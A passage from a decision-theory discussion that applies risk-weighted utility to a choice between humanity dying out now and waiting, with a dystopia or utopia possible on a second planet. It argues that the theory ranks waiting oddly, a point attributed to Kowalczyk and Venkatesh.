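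- **Dying out now** leaves the gamble on the second planet in place, which is worth −2.
- **Waiting** gives a 15% chance of −100, a 50% chance of 0 and a 35% chance of +100. That is worth −100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5.

Waiting could only remove a gamble that the cautious person thinks is bad, yet the theory rates waiting as much worse. The new middle outcome cuts the utopia's weight by three-quarters but the dystopia's by less than half. Someone whose only aim was to prevent suffering would wait, because waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the second planet. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon risk-weighted utility.
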